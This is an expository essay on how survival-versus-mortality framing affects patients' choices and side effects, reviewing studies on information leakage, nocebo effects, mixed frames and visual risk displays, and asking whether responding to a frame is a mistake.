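Stronger evidence that framing has consequences comes from studies of side effects. Warning patients about a side effect can make them more likely to experience it (a nocebo effect). *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (Barnes, Faasse and colleagues, 2019) reviewed four studies that described the same risk in positive or negative terms. In one, patients with heart or lung disease received a real flu vaccine. About half learned that 60% of people will not get a sore arm, and the rest learned that 40% will. The wording for several other side effects varied in the same way.

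Three days later, the patients who had read the positive wording reported fewer side effects. Reports of muscle pain and chills were about 17% to 19% lower, and absence from work was about 8% lower. The difference in absence matters because positive wording might lead people to describe the same symptoms more favorably, but that alone would not get them back to work. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that read the positive wording came closer to the true figure.

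The other three studies used fake treatments on healthy volunteers, with mixed results:

- In a study of a dummy tablet, 32.4% of people reported side effects they blamed on it after positive wording, against 46.5% after negative wording. The leaflets also differed in another way, because one called a headache "uncommon" and the other "very common", so the numbers were not the only thing that changed.
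- Volunteers who took a dummy anti-anxiety pill reported fewer side effects after positive wording when researchers asked 15 minutes later. The difference was gone after 24 hours.
- Sham brain stimulation produced headaches whichever wording people heard, with no significant difference between the two.

Barnes and colleagues put the three positive results at correlations of 0.11 to 0.24, or a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which is about the size of the average framing effect on choices. The body of evidence is small, and only the vaccine trial involved patients. But sore muscles and missed work are real harms, and rewording a leaflet can reduce them without changing any of the facts.

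These results are compatible with Arkes and colleagues' argument because the results concern a different kind of harm. Arkes and colleagues ask whether people suffer when their own choices are inconsistent. The vaccine patients each read one description, had the injection and felt better or worse afterwards, depending partly on which wording the researchers had given them. The wording could therefore make a patient's arm sorer even if framing never affected that patient's decisions.

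## Is it a mistake to respond to the frame?

Many decision theorists think it is a mistake. A patient who accepts an operation with "90% survival" but would refuse it with "10% mortality" is choosing differently on the same facts. Some psychologists reply that doctors don't pick their words at random, so a patient can learn something from which number the doctor gives. Experiments support this reply for some framing effects. But people also respond to a frame when they know that a computer picked it by chance, which is much harder to defend.

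### The case for error

Imagine two patients who have the same illness and want the same things from treatment. One hears "90% survival" and accepts the operation, while the other hears "10% mortality" and refuses. An observer who knows nothing about the merits of the operation can still conclude that one of them has chosen badly, because the operation either is or isn't the better choice for people like them.

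That made framing experiments important in the debate about human rationality. Psychologists rarely know which option is best for a participant, but they can easily check whether people choose the same thing under both wordings. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from the results, in a passage *Framing Effects* quotes, that no theory of choice can be both a correct standard for choosing and an accurate description of how people choose. An accurate description has to include the framing effects that a correct standard has to forbid.

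Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges" (small changes in wording or layout that steer people's choices), told patients to ignore how a doctor words the odds. In a passage Gigerenzer quotes, they write that framing works because people "tend to be somewhat mindless, passive decision makers".

McKenzie and colleagues set out the argument's two assumptions: that one option is better for the patient, and that the patient learns nothing useful from the doctor's choice of words. If either is false, similar patients can respond differently to the two frames without anyone being wrong.

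### Why the wording changes people's minds

The simplest explanation is that "survive" has pleasant associations and "die" has unpleasant ones, and that these feelings affect how people see the treatment. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common explanation for the ground beef result, with "lean" having more pleasant associations than "fat". It applies even with only one treatment and one number, so it fits a patient judging a single operation.

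Prospect theory applies less well to that patient, because its explanation of the disease problem requires a choice between a gamble and a sure option. The theory also includes loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Loss aversion can't explain why people switch choices in the disease problem. They switch because the curve flattens, so each additional life saved or lost adds less weight than the one before. Under the square-root rule, 400 certain deaths weigh 20 and the gamble weighs 16.3. If every loss counts double, the weights become 40 and 32.7, and the gamble is still less painful by the same ratio.

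Loss aversion could contribute to the framing effect when there is only one treatment. A patient whose reference point is everyone surviving will count 10 deaths in 100 as losses, and one whose reference point is no one surviving will count 90 survivors as gains. But the operation would look better in the survival frame even if losses and gains had equal weight, because gains are good and losses are bad, so loss aversion would only make the difference larger.

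Associations don't explain everything either. In the mail survey about two drugs, death rates made the new drug look better than survival rates did. Any dislike of the word "mortality" should have applied to both drugs, so people must have been responding to something else, probably the size of the numbers.

Alternatively, a frame may change which reasons people think of first, as query theory holds. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) asked people to list their arguments about the disease problem. Those who read about gains listed arguments for the sure program earlier and more often than those who read about losses, and this shift partly explained their different choices. A patient who hears "10% mortality" may likewise think first of reasons to refuse.

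These explanations describe the mental processes behind people's responses to the frame, but they don't settle whether responding to it is a mistake. Unease at the word "mortality" misleads a patient only if the doctor's choice of that word gives no information about how good the operation is.

### What a listener can learn from the frame

A survival rate of 90% is good news if 70% of patients survive without the operation, and bad news if 95% do. The patient often doesn't know the comparison figure. The doctor usually does, and it may affect whether the doctor gives the survival rate or the mortality rate. If so, the patient can infer something about the comparison figure from the doctor's wording, which is called information leakage.

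Sher and McKenzie show that it follows from ordinary probability theory. Suppose that half of all treatments are better than the alternative, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 90% of the better treatments but only 60% of the rest. (These figures are made up.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

P(better, after hearing "survival") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

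P(better, after hearing "mortality") = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.20

Before the doctor speaks, the patient has reason to think there is a 50% chance that the treatment is better than the alternative. Hearing the survival rate raises that to 60%, and hearing the mortality rate lowers it to 20%. The mortality rate moves the estimate further because doctors in this example seldom quote it. If they quoted survival equally often for good and bad treatments, the wording would leave the patient's estimate at 50%.

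Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, propose a stricter test than logical equivalence. Two frames are equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent, but they can fail this test. When they do, a patient who treats them differently is not being irrational.

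Sher and McKenzie argue that patients can learn different things from "90% survive" and "10% die", even though each statement implies the other. A patient who hears the first learns that a doctor said "90% survive", which does not follow from a doctor having said "10% die".

This account needs evidence that speakers do choose frames in this way and that listeners notice. McKenzie and Nelson tested both in 2003, using cups of water and medical treatments. When fewer patients survived without the surgery than with it, 80% to 94% of participants in the role of speaker chose to describe the surgery by its survival rate, according to Gigerenzer. Fewer did so when more patients survived without it.

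Listeners drew the matching conclusions. They were more likely to think that an old treatment had saved fewer people than a new one when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate. They were also more likely to think that a glass had been full earlier if someone called it "half empty" rather than "half full". McKenzie and colleagues point out that people usually describe a glass by how full it is, so "half empty" is the more unusual phrase, and listeners drew a stronger conclusion from it. If doctors usually quote survival rates, listeners should likewise draw a stronger conclusion from a mortality rate.

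Later experiments found that this also happens outside questionnaires. Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and report the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had five black sides and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice, so that even a die with one black side often landed on black. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of people whose die had one black side reported how often it landed on black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks in six rolls is more than expected from a die with one black side and fewer than expected from a die with five.

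In another experiment, researchers gave participants one full cup and one empty cup and had them pour half the water from the full cup into the empty one. The researchers then asked for either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full. Follow-up questions showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so they were not trying to guess what the researchers wanted.

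A speaker's choice of frame also reveals what they think of what they are describing. In a 1989 study, people gave a research team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead asked people to describe a team. Some read about a brilliant team and others about a hopeless one with the same success rate. The brilliant team had taken on very hard projects, so there was no obvious rate to compare it with. People were still much more likely to report successes when describing the brilliant team than when describing the hopeless one. A manager who hears about a team's successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team and spend more on it.

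### A doctor's survival rate as advice

Gigerenzer uses these results to defend the patient whom Thaler and Sunstein criticize. The patient has a serious heart disease, and the doctor reports either that 90% of patients are alive five years after surgery or that 10% are dead. To choose sensibly, the patient needs to know how many would be alive without surgery, which neither figure includes. Gigerenzer argues that a doctor can quote the survival rate to convey that surgery is much better than no surgery, and in effect recommend it, so a patient who takes the hint is listening carefully.

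That is a good defense if doctors choose their words in this way, but the speakers in McKenzie and Nelson's experiment were research participants filling in questionnaires. A doctor who quotes survival rates to everyone, out of kindness or habit, gives no hint about any particular operation. A surgeon who wants to perform more operations may quote them for the ones patients are hardest to persuade to have, and then a patient who takes the hint will choose worse than one who ignores it. The patient could also ask how many people survive without surgery, which is better than inferring it from the doctor's wording.

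Leakage also justifies the direction of a framing effect more clearly than its size. A patient who hears a mortality rate may have good reason to be somewhat warier, but nobody can say how much, because nobody has measured how often doctors quote mortality rates and survival rates for good and bad treatments.

The 1982 lung cancer problem is particularly hard to explain by leakage. Participants saw figures for both surgery and radiation, so they didn't have to guess the alternative to surgery. Both treatments also had the same frame, and it isn't obvious why a speaker who gives survival rates for both would be recommending surgery. The effect was no smaller among physicians, who presumably needed hints less than clinic patients did.

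### Do these inferences cause the effect?

Listeners might draw conclusions from a frame but choose for some other reason, such as how pleasant the word sounds. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) includes two experiments from 2017 that tried to link listeners' conclusions to their choices. The experiments described a basketball player as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots the previous season.

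Participants in one group each read one of these descriptions and rated how valuable the player would be to a team. As usual, they rated him higher when they read about the shots he had made. People in a second group read the same descriptions and guessed how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made 40%" tended to guess lower than those who read "missed 60%", and a lower typical rate makes 40% look better. Each person in a third group read both numbers (made 40% and missed 60%) and one guess from the second group. They rated the player higher if the guess came from someone who had read "made", even though they had not seen a one-sided description themselves.

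The difference in their ratings was similar to the ordinary framing effect, so the inferences people draw from a frame are enough to produce an effect of about that size. These inferences may not be the only cause, because someone who reads "missed 60%" could both infer that other players do better and dislike the word "missed".

People who already know how often typical players score should have less use for the hint. In the other experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player. To check whether they were just harder to sway in general, the researchers also asked them about a medical treatment that 85% of patients survive for five years. On that question, framing affected the basketball experts as much as everyone else. The researchers could not assign people to know about basketball, so the experts may have differed in other ways, but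 any such difference would have to reduce the framing effect for basketball and not for medicine.

### When the listener knows that the frame is arbitrary

If people respond to a frame because of what the speaker's choice reveals, they should stop when the speaker didn't choose it. Leong tested this with 439 students, using the same basketball player. Half learned that a fellow recruiter had decided how to describe his record, and the others learned that a computer had decided at random.

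Students rated the player higher after reading "made" than after reading "missed", with a d of about 0.47 overall. The effect was not detectably different when a computer rather than a person had picked the words. With about 110 students in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate reduction, but the effect clearly did not disappear when a computer picked them.

Two more experiments used a package of ground beef with a torn label. In one, the tear left only "85% lean" or only "15% fat" for a friend to read out, so the friend's choice of words meant little. In the other, some students learned that the friend had used the number missing from the label, which should have made the wording mean more. The framing effect stayed about the same in both experiments.

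Leong suggests that people draw these conclusions quickly and without noticing, so being told about the computer doesn't stop them. Sher and McKenzie had anticipated this with an analogy. Even if Bob knows that Sue's mouth curls up slightly because of a nervous disorder, she may still look happy to him.

That could be right, but the words' associations explain the same result more simply. "Made" sounds better than "missed" whether a person or a computer picked the word. Even if Leong is right about the cause, the students in the computer group made a mistake by Sher and McKenzie's own standard, because they knew the choice of words carried no information and still let it change their ratings.

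McKenzie and colleagues use a distinction from the psychologist David Funder, who calls a response an "error" if it breaks a rule of reasoning in an experimenter's task, and a "mistake" if it leads to bad results in ordinary life. Visual illusions are errors. Two drawn tabletops of the same shape can look quite different because people see the drawing as a scene with depth, a habit that serves them well around real tables. Responding to a frame that a computer picked could be the same kind of error, caused by a habit that works when the speaker is a person who knows something. McKenzie and colleagues argue that most framing effects are not even errors, but Leong's experiment is an exception because the students knew how the words had been chosen.

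Leong then used a game instead of a story, which the 146 students played in pairs. In each round, the speaker saw two partly filled cups and described one to the listener by how full or how empty it was. The listener, who saw neither cup, guessed whether the described cup was fuller or emptier than the other. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the listener guessed correctly, but for the next 16, the speaker scored only when the listener was wrong.

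| Share of rounds | Interests aligned | Interests opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker said "full" when the other cup was emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker said "full" when the other cup was fuller | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after a "full" description | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after an "empty" description | 33% | 50% |

Speakers chose words that fitted the comparison when the players' interests were aligned, and listeners drew the right conclusion. When their interests were opposed, the speakers' choice of words no longer depended on the comparison, and listeners rightly stopped relying on it.

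The game shows that people can stop drawing conclusions from a frame, but it shows less about framing effects than it seems to. Listeners guessed which cup was fuller and didn't rate the cups, so they had no chance to like one more because of a pleasant word. Some may also have matched "full" with "fuller". Leong checked for this matching with another 49 pairs whose interests were aligned, asking listeners whether the unseen comparison cup was fuller or emptier than the one the speaker had described. Pairs then settled on the opposite code as often as the expected one, each in 40% of rounds.

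Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, give stronger evidence, because they measured the framing effect itself. In six experiments with 1,211 people, they either limited the speaker's freedom to choose a frame or made the speaker a competitor. Limiting the speaker's freedom reduced the effect only occasionally, mainly when the same people saw both situations, whereas competition reduced it consistently. People seem to discount a frame more readily when they have a reason to distrust the speaker than when they learn that the speaker couldn't choose it.

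Suspicion offers some protection against a salesman, but less against accidental wording. A patient who reads a mortality rate because a hospital's form has a box for deaths has no reason to suspect that someone chose the wording to influence them.

### "At least 200 people will be saved"

Leakage explains the disease problem less well than it explains ratings of a single treatment. That problem describes the sure program and the gamble in the same frame, so the wording would have to give a listener information in favor of only one of them. Sher and McKenzie looked for signs of this in exploratory experiments. Participants read complete descriptions of both programs, said which they preferred, and then described them to an imaginary committee by filling in blanks.

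Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it by the number of people it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the way speakers described the sure program was evidence of which program they preferred. But people mostly described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 are saved and a chance that 600 die, whichever program they preferred. The standard problem describes both programs in terms of "saved" or both in terms of "die", and Sher and McKenzie leave open what a listener should conclude from that.

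The psychologist David Mandel explained the disease problem differently in 2014. According to McKenzie and colleagues, he argued that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". People often use numbers this way in conversation. Someone who says "yes, I have $20" when a friend asks to borrow that much may well have $50.

Read the same way, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will, so at most 200 of the 600 live. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so the sure program is at least as good as the gamble in the lives-saved version and no better in the deaths version. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has a reason to choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second. This does not violate description invariance, because on this reading the two versions describe different outcomes.

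McKenzie and colleagues doubt that Mandel's "at least" reading is the whole explanation. People show a similar pattern when they gamble for money, and they are unlikely to read a sure gain of $240 as $240 or more. The "at least" reading also seems unnatural for a hospital's record that 90 of 100 patients lived, since the record counts past outcomes. Mandel's argument may excuse some of the people who switch in the disease problem, but it hardly excuses a patient who reacts to a single survival rate.

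The linguist Bart Geurts objected to the equivalence on other grounds. He argued that "It's good that 200 people will be saved" makes sense while "It's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous, so the two descriptions can't have quite the same meaning. McKenzie and colleagues replied that it's unclear why this should matter to a choice if both descriptions give the listener the same information.

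### When neither option is better

The case for error also assumes that one of the options is better for the person choosing. Standard theories of rational choice guarantee this with a rule called completeness, under which a person must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

McKenzie and colleagues think this standard is too demanding. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which buying it becomes a bad deal. Similarly, a patient with lung cancer may care about both surviving the treatment and living past five years without having a fixed rate for trading one for the other.

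Having no fixed rate of exchange is different from being indifferent. A patient who was exactly indifferent between surgery and radiation would prefer surgery after the slightest improvement in it, such as 91 patients in 100 surviving the operation instead of 90. A patient with no fixed rate of exchange could be just as unsure as before. If that patient chooses surgery in the survival frame and radiation in the mortality frame, neither choice is worse than the other by the patient's own values, so neither is an error.

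The argument probably covers many real decisions about serious illness. By this argument, the patient's choice is permissible, but the frame is no more a reason for it than a coin toss would be. The argument also doesn't apply when a question has a right answer. In the survey about two drugs, many people did not rate the new one as more effective even though they had read that its survival rate was higher. Uncertainty about their own values can't explain this, because they were judging a fact about the drugs. McKenzie and colleagues also accept that individually harmless choices can be errors in combination, as with Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles that left people $10 worse off.

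The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues more boldly that responding to frames can be part of what makes someone rational. He developed this argument in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and a later article, and McKenzie and colleagues summarize it. He says a rational person whose values conflict should look at the choice from the point of view of each value, describe it in terms that suit that view, and then compare what the views share and where they differ.

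McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about. The student wanted both to leave the country to fight the Nazis and to stay home to support his mother. He wants to go when he thinks of leaving as joining the fight, and to stay when he thinks of it as abandoning his mother. His preference changes with the description, but that could be because he takes both duties seriously. Someone who saw only one description would understand the choice less well.

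It is less clear that this defends anyone in a framing experiment. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic, but they note that philosophers have not settled how to choose rationally when values conflict, and that it is hard to show that a particular framing effect comes from this kind of flexibility. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple risky-choice effects.

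Another difficulty is that Sartre's student knows both descriptions and moves between them, while a patient who hears only "10% mortality" has just the description the doctor chose. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in a review that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. A patient who did so would show the flexibility that Bermúdez admires, but the size of the framing effects in experiments suggests that many people don't reframe.

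### Do people think it is a mistake?

Kahneman and Tversky thought that the people in their experiments would agree that responding to the frame is a mistake. In 1984 they wrote that participants who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, though both frames still influenced them. Kahneman repeated the point in the autobiography he wrote after winning the Nobel Prize. McKenzie and colleagues note that neither of them reported any data to support it.

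The existing data are mixed. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had chosen different programs in the two versions of the disease problem whether the versions should be treated alike. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

In one of McKenzie and colleagues' newer experiments, people rated how lean ground beef was after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and let them revise their answers, but only 15% of all participants did. Those who had given different ratings thought doing so was slightly reasonable, while those who had given the same rating thought giving different ones was unreasonable. Everyone then read an argument for description invariance and an argument based on information leakage, and just 2% changed their ratings afterward.

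People may defend an answer because they have already given it, so these judgments are weak evidence that the answers were reasonable. They are better evidence against Kahneman's claim that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. (McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that Nielsen and Rehbeck, who approached the question differently in 2022, got rather different results.)

Another of the experiments avoided this problem by asking participants about somebody else. A doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick, and participants said whether it would be a mistake for the patient to let the doctor's wording influence her. They also saw the results in a pie chart, which made it easy to see that the two numbers were equivalent. Just over half thought that responding to the wording would be in the patient's interest.

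## Can a speaker avoid choosing a frame by giving both chances?

Giving both chances only partly avoids the choice of frame. If every patient hears that 90% live and 10% die, the doctor can no longer sway anyone by picking one number over the other. But in most trials of mixed frames, people who read both numbers chose much like people who read only the survival rate. The writer also still decides which number comes first and what text surrounds the numbers.

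### The proposal to state the whole result

Thaler and Sunstein argue that every message has some frame, so somebody has to choose it, and they treat this as a reason to accept nudges. Gigerenzer replies that a speaker can simply give the whole result, as in "90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead". In Gigerenzer's view, a doctor hints at a recommendation by leaving half of the result unsaid, so adding the other half removes the hint.

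Giving both the survival and mortality rates can remove a useful hint. Suppose a doctor has been quoting survival rates only for worthwhile operations. A patient who now hears both rates loses that clue to whether the operation is worthwhile, and gains only a number she could have found by subtraction. She still doesn't know how many people survive without surgery. The doctor could tell her that 90 of 100 patients are alive five years after surgery, compared with 70 of 100 without it. But that is a survival frame again, and giving both rates for each option takes four numbers.

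### Completing the disease problem

Gigerenzer's evidence comes from the disease problem, whose standard version describes the gamble completely but the sure program only partly. He cites experiments by Kühberger, by Kühberger and Tanner, and by Mandel in which the framing effect disappeared once the sure program was described completely. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* cites eight publications for the same finding.

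One explanation, the explicated valence account, is that people compare how good or bad each description sounds. Give a description +1 if it contains only good news, −1 if it contains only bad news and 0 if it contains both. People's liking for the gamble then depends on the gamble's score minus the sure program's score:

- In the standard survival version, this is 0 − 1 = −1, so people avoid the gamble.
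- In the standard mortality version, it is 0 − (−1) = +1, so people take the gamble.
- With complete descriptions, every score is 0, so the wording should make no difference.

The same arithmetic fits two odder results. The framing effect reverses when experimenters describe the sure programs only by what will not happen ("400 people will not be saved" in the survival version, "200 people will not die" in the mortality version). The effect grows when they describe the gamble only by the chance that nobody is saved in the survival version, and only by the chance that nobody dies in the mortality version. So Gigerenzer is right that leaving out half of a result matters a great deal in this problem.

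It is less certain that completing the result removes the effect entirely. The 2024 study that introduced this scoring gave 1,427 people four choices each, using every combination of partial and complete descriptions. The scores predicted choices well, but some framing effect always remained, even when both options were complete. Only 97 people were in that last comparison, so it was weak evidence against the earlier experiments.

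The replication was much larger, with 1,697 American participants. Its design assigned about 480 of them to complete descriptions, enough for an 84% chance of detecting a small effect (a d of 0.2). It also varied which program came first, because the 2024 study had always listed the sure one first, an order that can enlarge the effect. The effect persisted, and earlier experiments may have reported none because a small remaining effect is easy to miss.

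Giving both numbers also removes an ambiguity, since "200 people will be saved and 400 will not" can hardly mean that at least 200 will be saved. Mandel and others have tried to remove the same ambiguity by adding the word "exactly". According to the replication's interpretation of this research, ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem necessary.

None of this quite tests Gigerenzer's sentence. Both of the replication's complete descriptions give both numbers, but the survival version says how many are saved and not saved, while the mortality version says how many do not die and die. That difference in verbs may account for the effect that remains. Gigerenzer's sentence contains both "alive" and "dead", and everyone would hear the same wording.

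### What people choose after reading both numbers

Experiments on treatment choices are closer to what a doctor would want to know. One group reads survival rates, another reads death rates, and a third reads both. If the mixed frame were a compromise, the third group's choices should fall about halfway between those of the other two.

O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, put this to 208 visitors at an open house of the Ontario Cancer Institute and 216 nursing students. Some answered on paper and others at a computer terminal, which made no significant difference, and neither did their age, sex or profession. The frame did matter, and the researchers traced the bias mainly to whether the word "survive" appeared in the description. The positive and mixed frames both contained it, and the negative frame didn't. (The effect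 also ran in the opposite direction to the one they had predicted.)

The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a 1989 experiment by O'Connor that offered a choice between a more toxic treatment with higher survival and a milder one with lower survival. The toxic treatment was less desirable to people who read only death rates than to people who read survival rates or both. The review rates the experiment's quality as low.

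The most detailed figures come from Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*. They gave 420 first-year medical students in China a version of the lung cancer problem and got usable answers from 404. In this version, surgery kills half of the patients at once but leaves 40 of 100 alive after five years, against 20 with radiation. Some students imagined being the patient, and others imagined advising one. They answered on a scale from 1 (confidently radiation) to 6 (confidently surgery), and these were the averages:

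| Whose decision | Survival frame | Mixed frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advice to a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Every group's average was below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so no group favored surgery overall. But students who read both numbers were more open to it than students who read only about deaths, and did not differ significantly from students who read only about survival. Among the advisers, the average for the mixed frame was about 70% of the way from the mortality average to the survival average.

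"Not significantly different" is a weak result because each group had only 60 to 75 students. Among the advisers, the true gap between the survival and mixed frames could be anything from zero to about 0.9 points, compared with a gap of 1.25 points between survival and mortality. When students chose for themselves, the three frames did not differ significantly, so the mixed frame had little framing effect to reduce. Peng and colleagues also report in their abstract that the frame mattered significantly more for advice than for the students' own choices, but in their results section they report that this difference was not significant.

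They also describe an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues in which one group saw survival curves, one saw mortality curves and one saw both. People who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those in either other group.

In these experiments, the death rate had most of its effect when it appeared alone. The mixed frame may show what people would choose with nothing hidden from them, which would mean that the mortality frame shifts their choices. It would then provide the neutral version of the probabilities that the 1982 experiment lacked. Or a reassuring word like "survive" may outweigh the death rate beside it, so that the mixed frame works as a survival frame even though it gives both numbers. The trials can't distinguish these readings, because nobody has shown that giving both numbers has a neutral effect on people's choices.

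People given both chances do not always answer like those given only survival rates. In the mail survey about two drugs, people who read every version answered much like those who read only death rates. In both the surgery study and the drug survey, people with all the numbers answered like those who saw only the frame that favored the more effective treatment, which was survival rates for surgery and death rates for the new drug. Perhaps people who see both numbers notice whichever one shows a benefit most clearly. But the drug survey's full version emphasized deaths, which could also explain its result, so a new experiment would have to test this guess.

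### Deaths and survivors from COVID-19

In the summer of 2020, researchers at the University of Cambridge were working out how a website should tell people their personal risk of dying if they caught COVID-19. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four surveys, the last of which tested frames on 2,500 people in the United Kingdom. Each person saw one of five mock-up results, with the risk of death set at 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% or 20%. Two of the mock-ups used the same scale and layout, but one gave the number of people who would survive and the other gave the number who would die.

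The survival version made people somewhat less cautious. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how worried they would be about activities such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a nursing home. The average was 4.61 with survival figures and 4.89 with death figures (d of about 0.18). People who saw survival figures were also more likely to agree that they would not be worried about catching the virus, and less likely to say that the result would make them anxious. Answers to a direct question about how worrying the result was did not clearly differ among the five mock-ups.

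These differences are small, and none of the planned comparisons between pairs of mock-ups was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They note that the correction was strict and may have hidden real effects.

The researchers also tested understanding by asking people to copy out the risk, as a percentage and as a number out of 10,000, while the answer was still on the screen. People shown survival figures had to report survivors and people shown death figures had to report deaths, so nobody had to subtract. Even so, the odds of a correct answer were lower with the survival scale than with the death scale, about three quarters as high for the percentage and half as high for the number out of 10,000, after allowing for differences in age, sex and skill with numbers. The researchers had not set out to test this, so the finding is exploratory.

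Freeman and colleagues offer two explanations. The news in 2020 reported deaths, so people were used to thinking about the disease that way. People may also read bad news more carefully than good news.

The size of the numbers may have mattered too. The four death rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000, but the matching survival rates are 99.99%, 99.9%, 98% and 80%, and the first three are hard to tell apart at a glance. The results give this some support. At the lowest risk, the survival scale did clearly worse than a plain text list of death rates on the question about 10,000 people, with about half the odds of a correct answer. At a 20% risk, the disadvantage disappeared, though that estimate is imprecise.

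When people ranked all five mock-ups, they liked the survival version fairly well, but their favorite was a death scale that also showed the risks of people of different ages. Freeman and colleagues recommend stating the deaths and translating them into survivors once, for example by writing "We would expect 2 in 1000 people to die" and then saying that 998 would live. They add that the translation may do more harm than good if the page is already full of numbers.

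This is sensible advice, but the experiment did not test it. Four of the mock-ups gave deaths, one gave survivors, and none gave both. The participants also read invented results about someone else's risk. The reason to add survivors is balance, since the exploratory results on understanding would by themselves favor giving only deaths.

### Pictures and curves

An icon array, or pictograph, seems to be a natural mixed frame. It is a grid of, say, 100 small figures, with 10 shaded to represent the patients who die. The reader sees both groups at once, in the right proportions, and the writer doesn't have to mention one before the other.

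The evidence that pictures reduce framing effects is thin. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for designers of patient decision aids, says only that visual formats "may also help to reduce bias". Armstrong's experiment shows that graphs can themselves cause framing effects. A survival curve starts at 100% and falls as patients die, while a mortality curve starts at zero and rises. Both curves show the same information, but people who saw only the mortality curve were less willing to have surgery.

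Icon arrays can do the same. In Zikmund's breast cancer experiment, the array that showed only survivors made people less keen on adding chemotherapy. But people who saw this simpler array more accurately reported the total chance of survival with each treatment, and they rated the array more highly. They were no better at reporting how much chemotherapy added to the chance of survival, which is the figure a patient needs to decide whether to have it.

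Other experiments in the cancer review also suggest that people find information harder to understand when they see more of it at once. In a 2008 study, people who saw graphs of two treatment options answered faster than people who saw four options at once, and were more accurate about how much a treatment reduced the risk. In a 2011 study, people understood four options better when they saw them two at a time. In a 2003 study, people saw the benefit of chemotherapy stated in four ways, first one at a time and then all together. Seeing all four together removed the differences in what people chose, but left them more confused than any single version had.

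A mixed frame involves roughly that trade-off, although these studies varied the number of options or formats and did not compare survival with mortality. The closest test of labeling both outcomes is a 2015 study of graphs showing the risk that a cancer returns. Some graphs gave only the number of people affected, and others also gave the number unaffected. People were slightly more accurate with both numbers, but the difference was not significant. One extra number on a simple graph therefore seems harmless. The trouble comes from doubling the number of figures in a complicated comparison. The 1982 lung cancer problem gives each reader six figures, three for each treatment, and a mixed version would need twelve.

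Pictures don't suit everyone either. One study in the review found that people read survival data more accurately from bar charts, icon arrays and simplified survival curves than from text, but in another, people said that words and numbers were easier to understand than charts. In an interview study of 26 people, only 6 read a survival graph correctly, and 25 preferred to hear their chances in positive terms, while one wanted both. Participants in a larger study were more divided: 43% preferred positive statements, 33% preferred negative ones and the rest had no preference. So a doctor who always gives both numbers will tell some patients a figure they would rather not hear.

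### What the speaker still has to choose

Of the two mixed frames that researchers have recommended, Gigerenzer's begins with the patients who are alive, and Freeman and colleagues' begins with the people who die. If query theory is right that earlier reasons carry more weight, "90% live and 10% die" should lead to more operations than "10% die and 90% live".

The trials of mixed frames provide little evidence about whether order matters. Peng and colleagues tested only one mixed version, and its order wasn't consistent. For surgery, it gave survivors first for the operation and deaths first for the next five years. A surgeon could alternate the order between patients to balance it across the clinic, but each patient would still hear one number first.

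Emphasis is harder to balance. "90% survive, but 10% die" and "10% die, but 90% survive" contain the same two numbers, but most listeners would take the first as a warning and the second as reassurance. Repetition also affects emphasis. The single translation that Freeman and colleagues suggest would appear on a page where the other figures are for deaths, so a reader would see the mortality frame many times and the survival frame once.

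If a leaflet covers three treatments, several time periods and a dozen side effects, giving both chances for every outcome could make the most important numbers hard to find. A writer who gives both for only some outcomes still has to choose which ones, and that choice can affect how serious each risk sounds. For example, giving the chances of both dying and surviving, but only the chance of lasting pain, would make the risk of death sound less serious without doing the same for the risk of pain.

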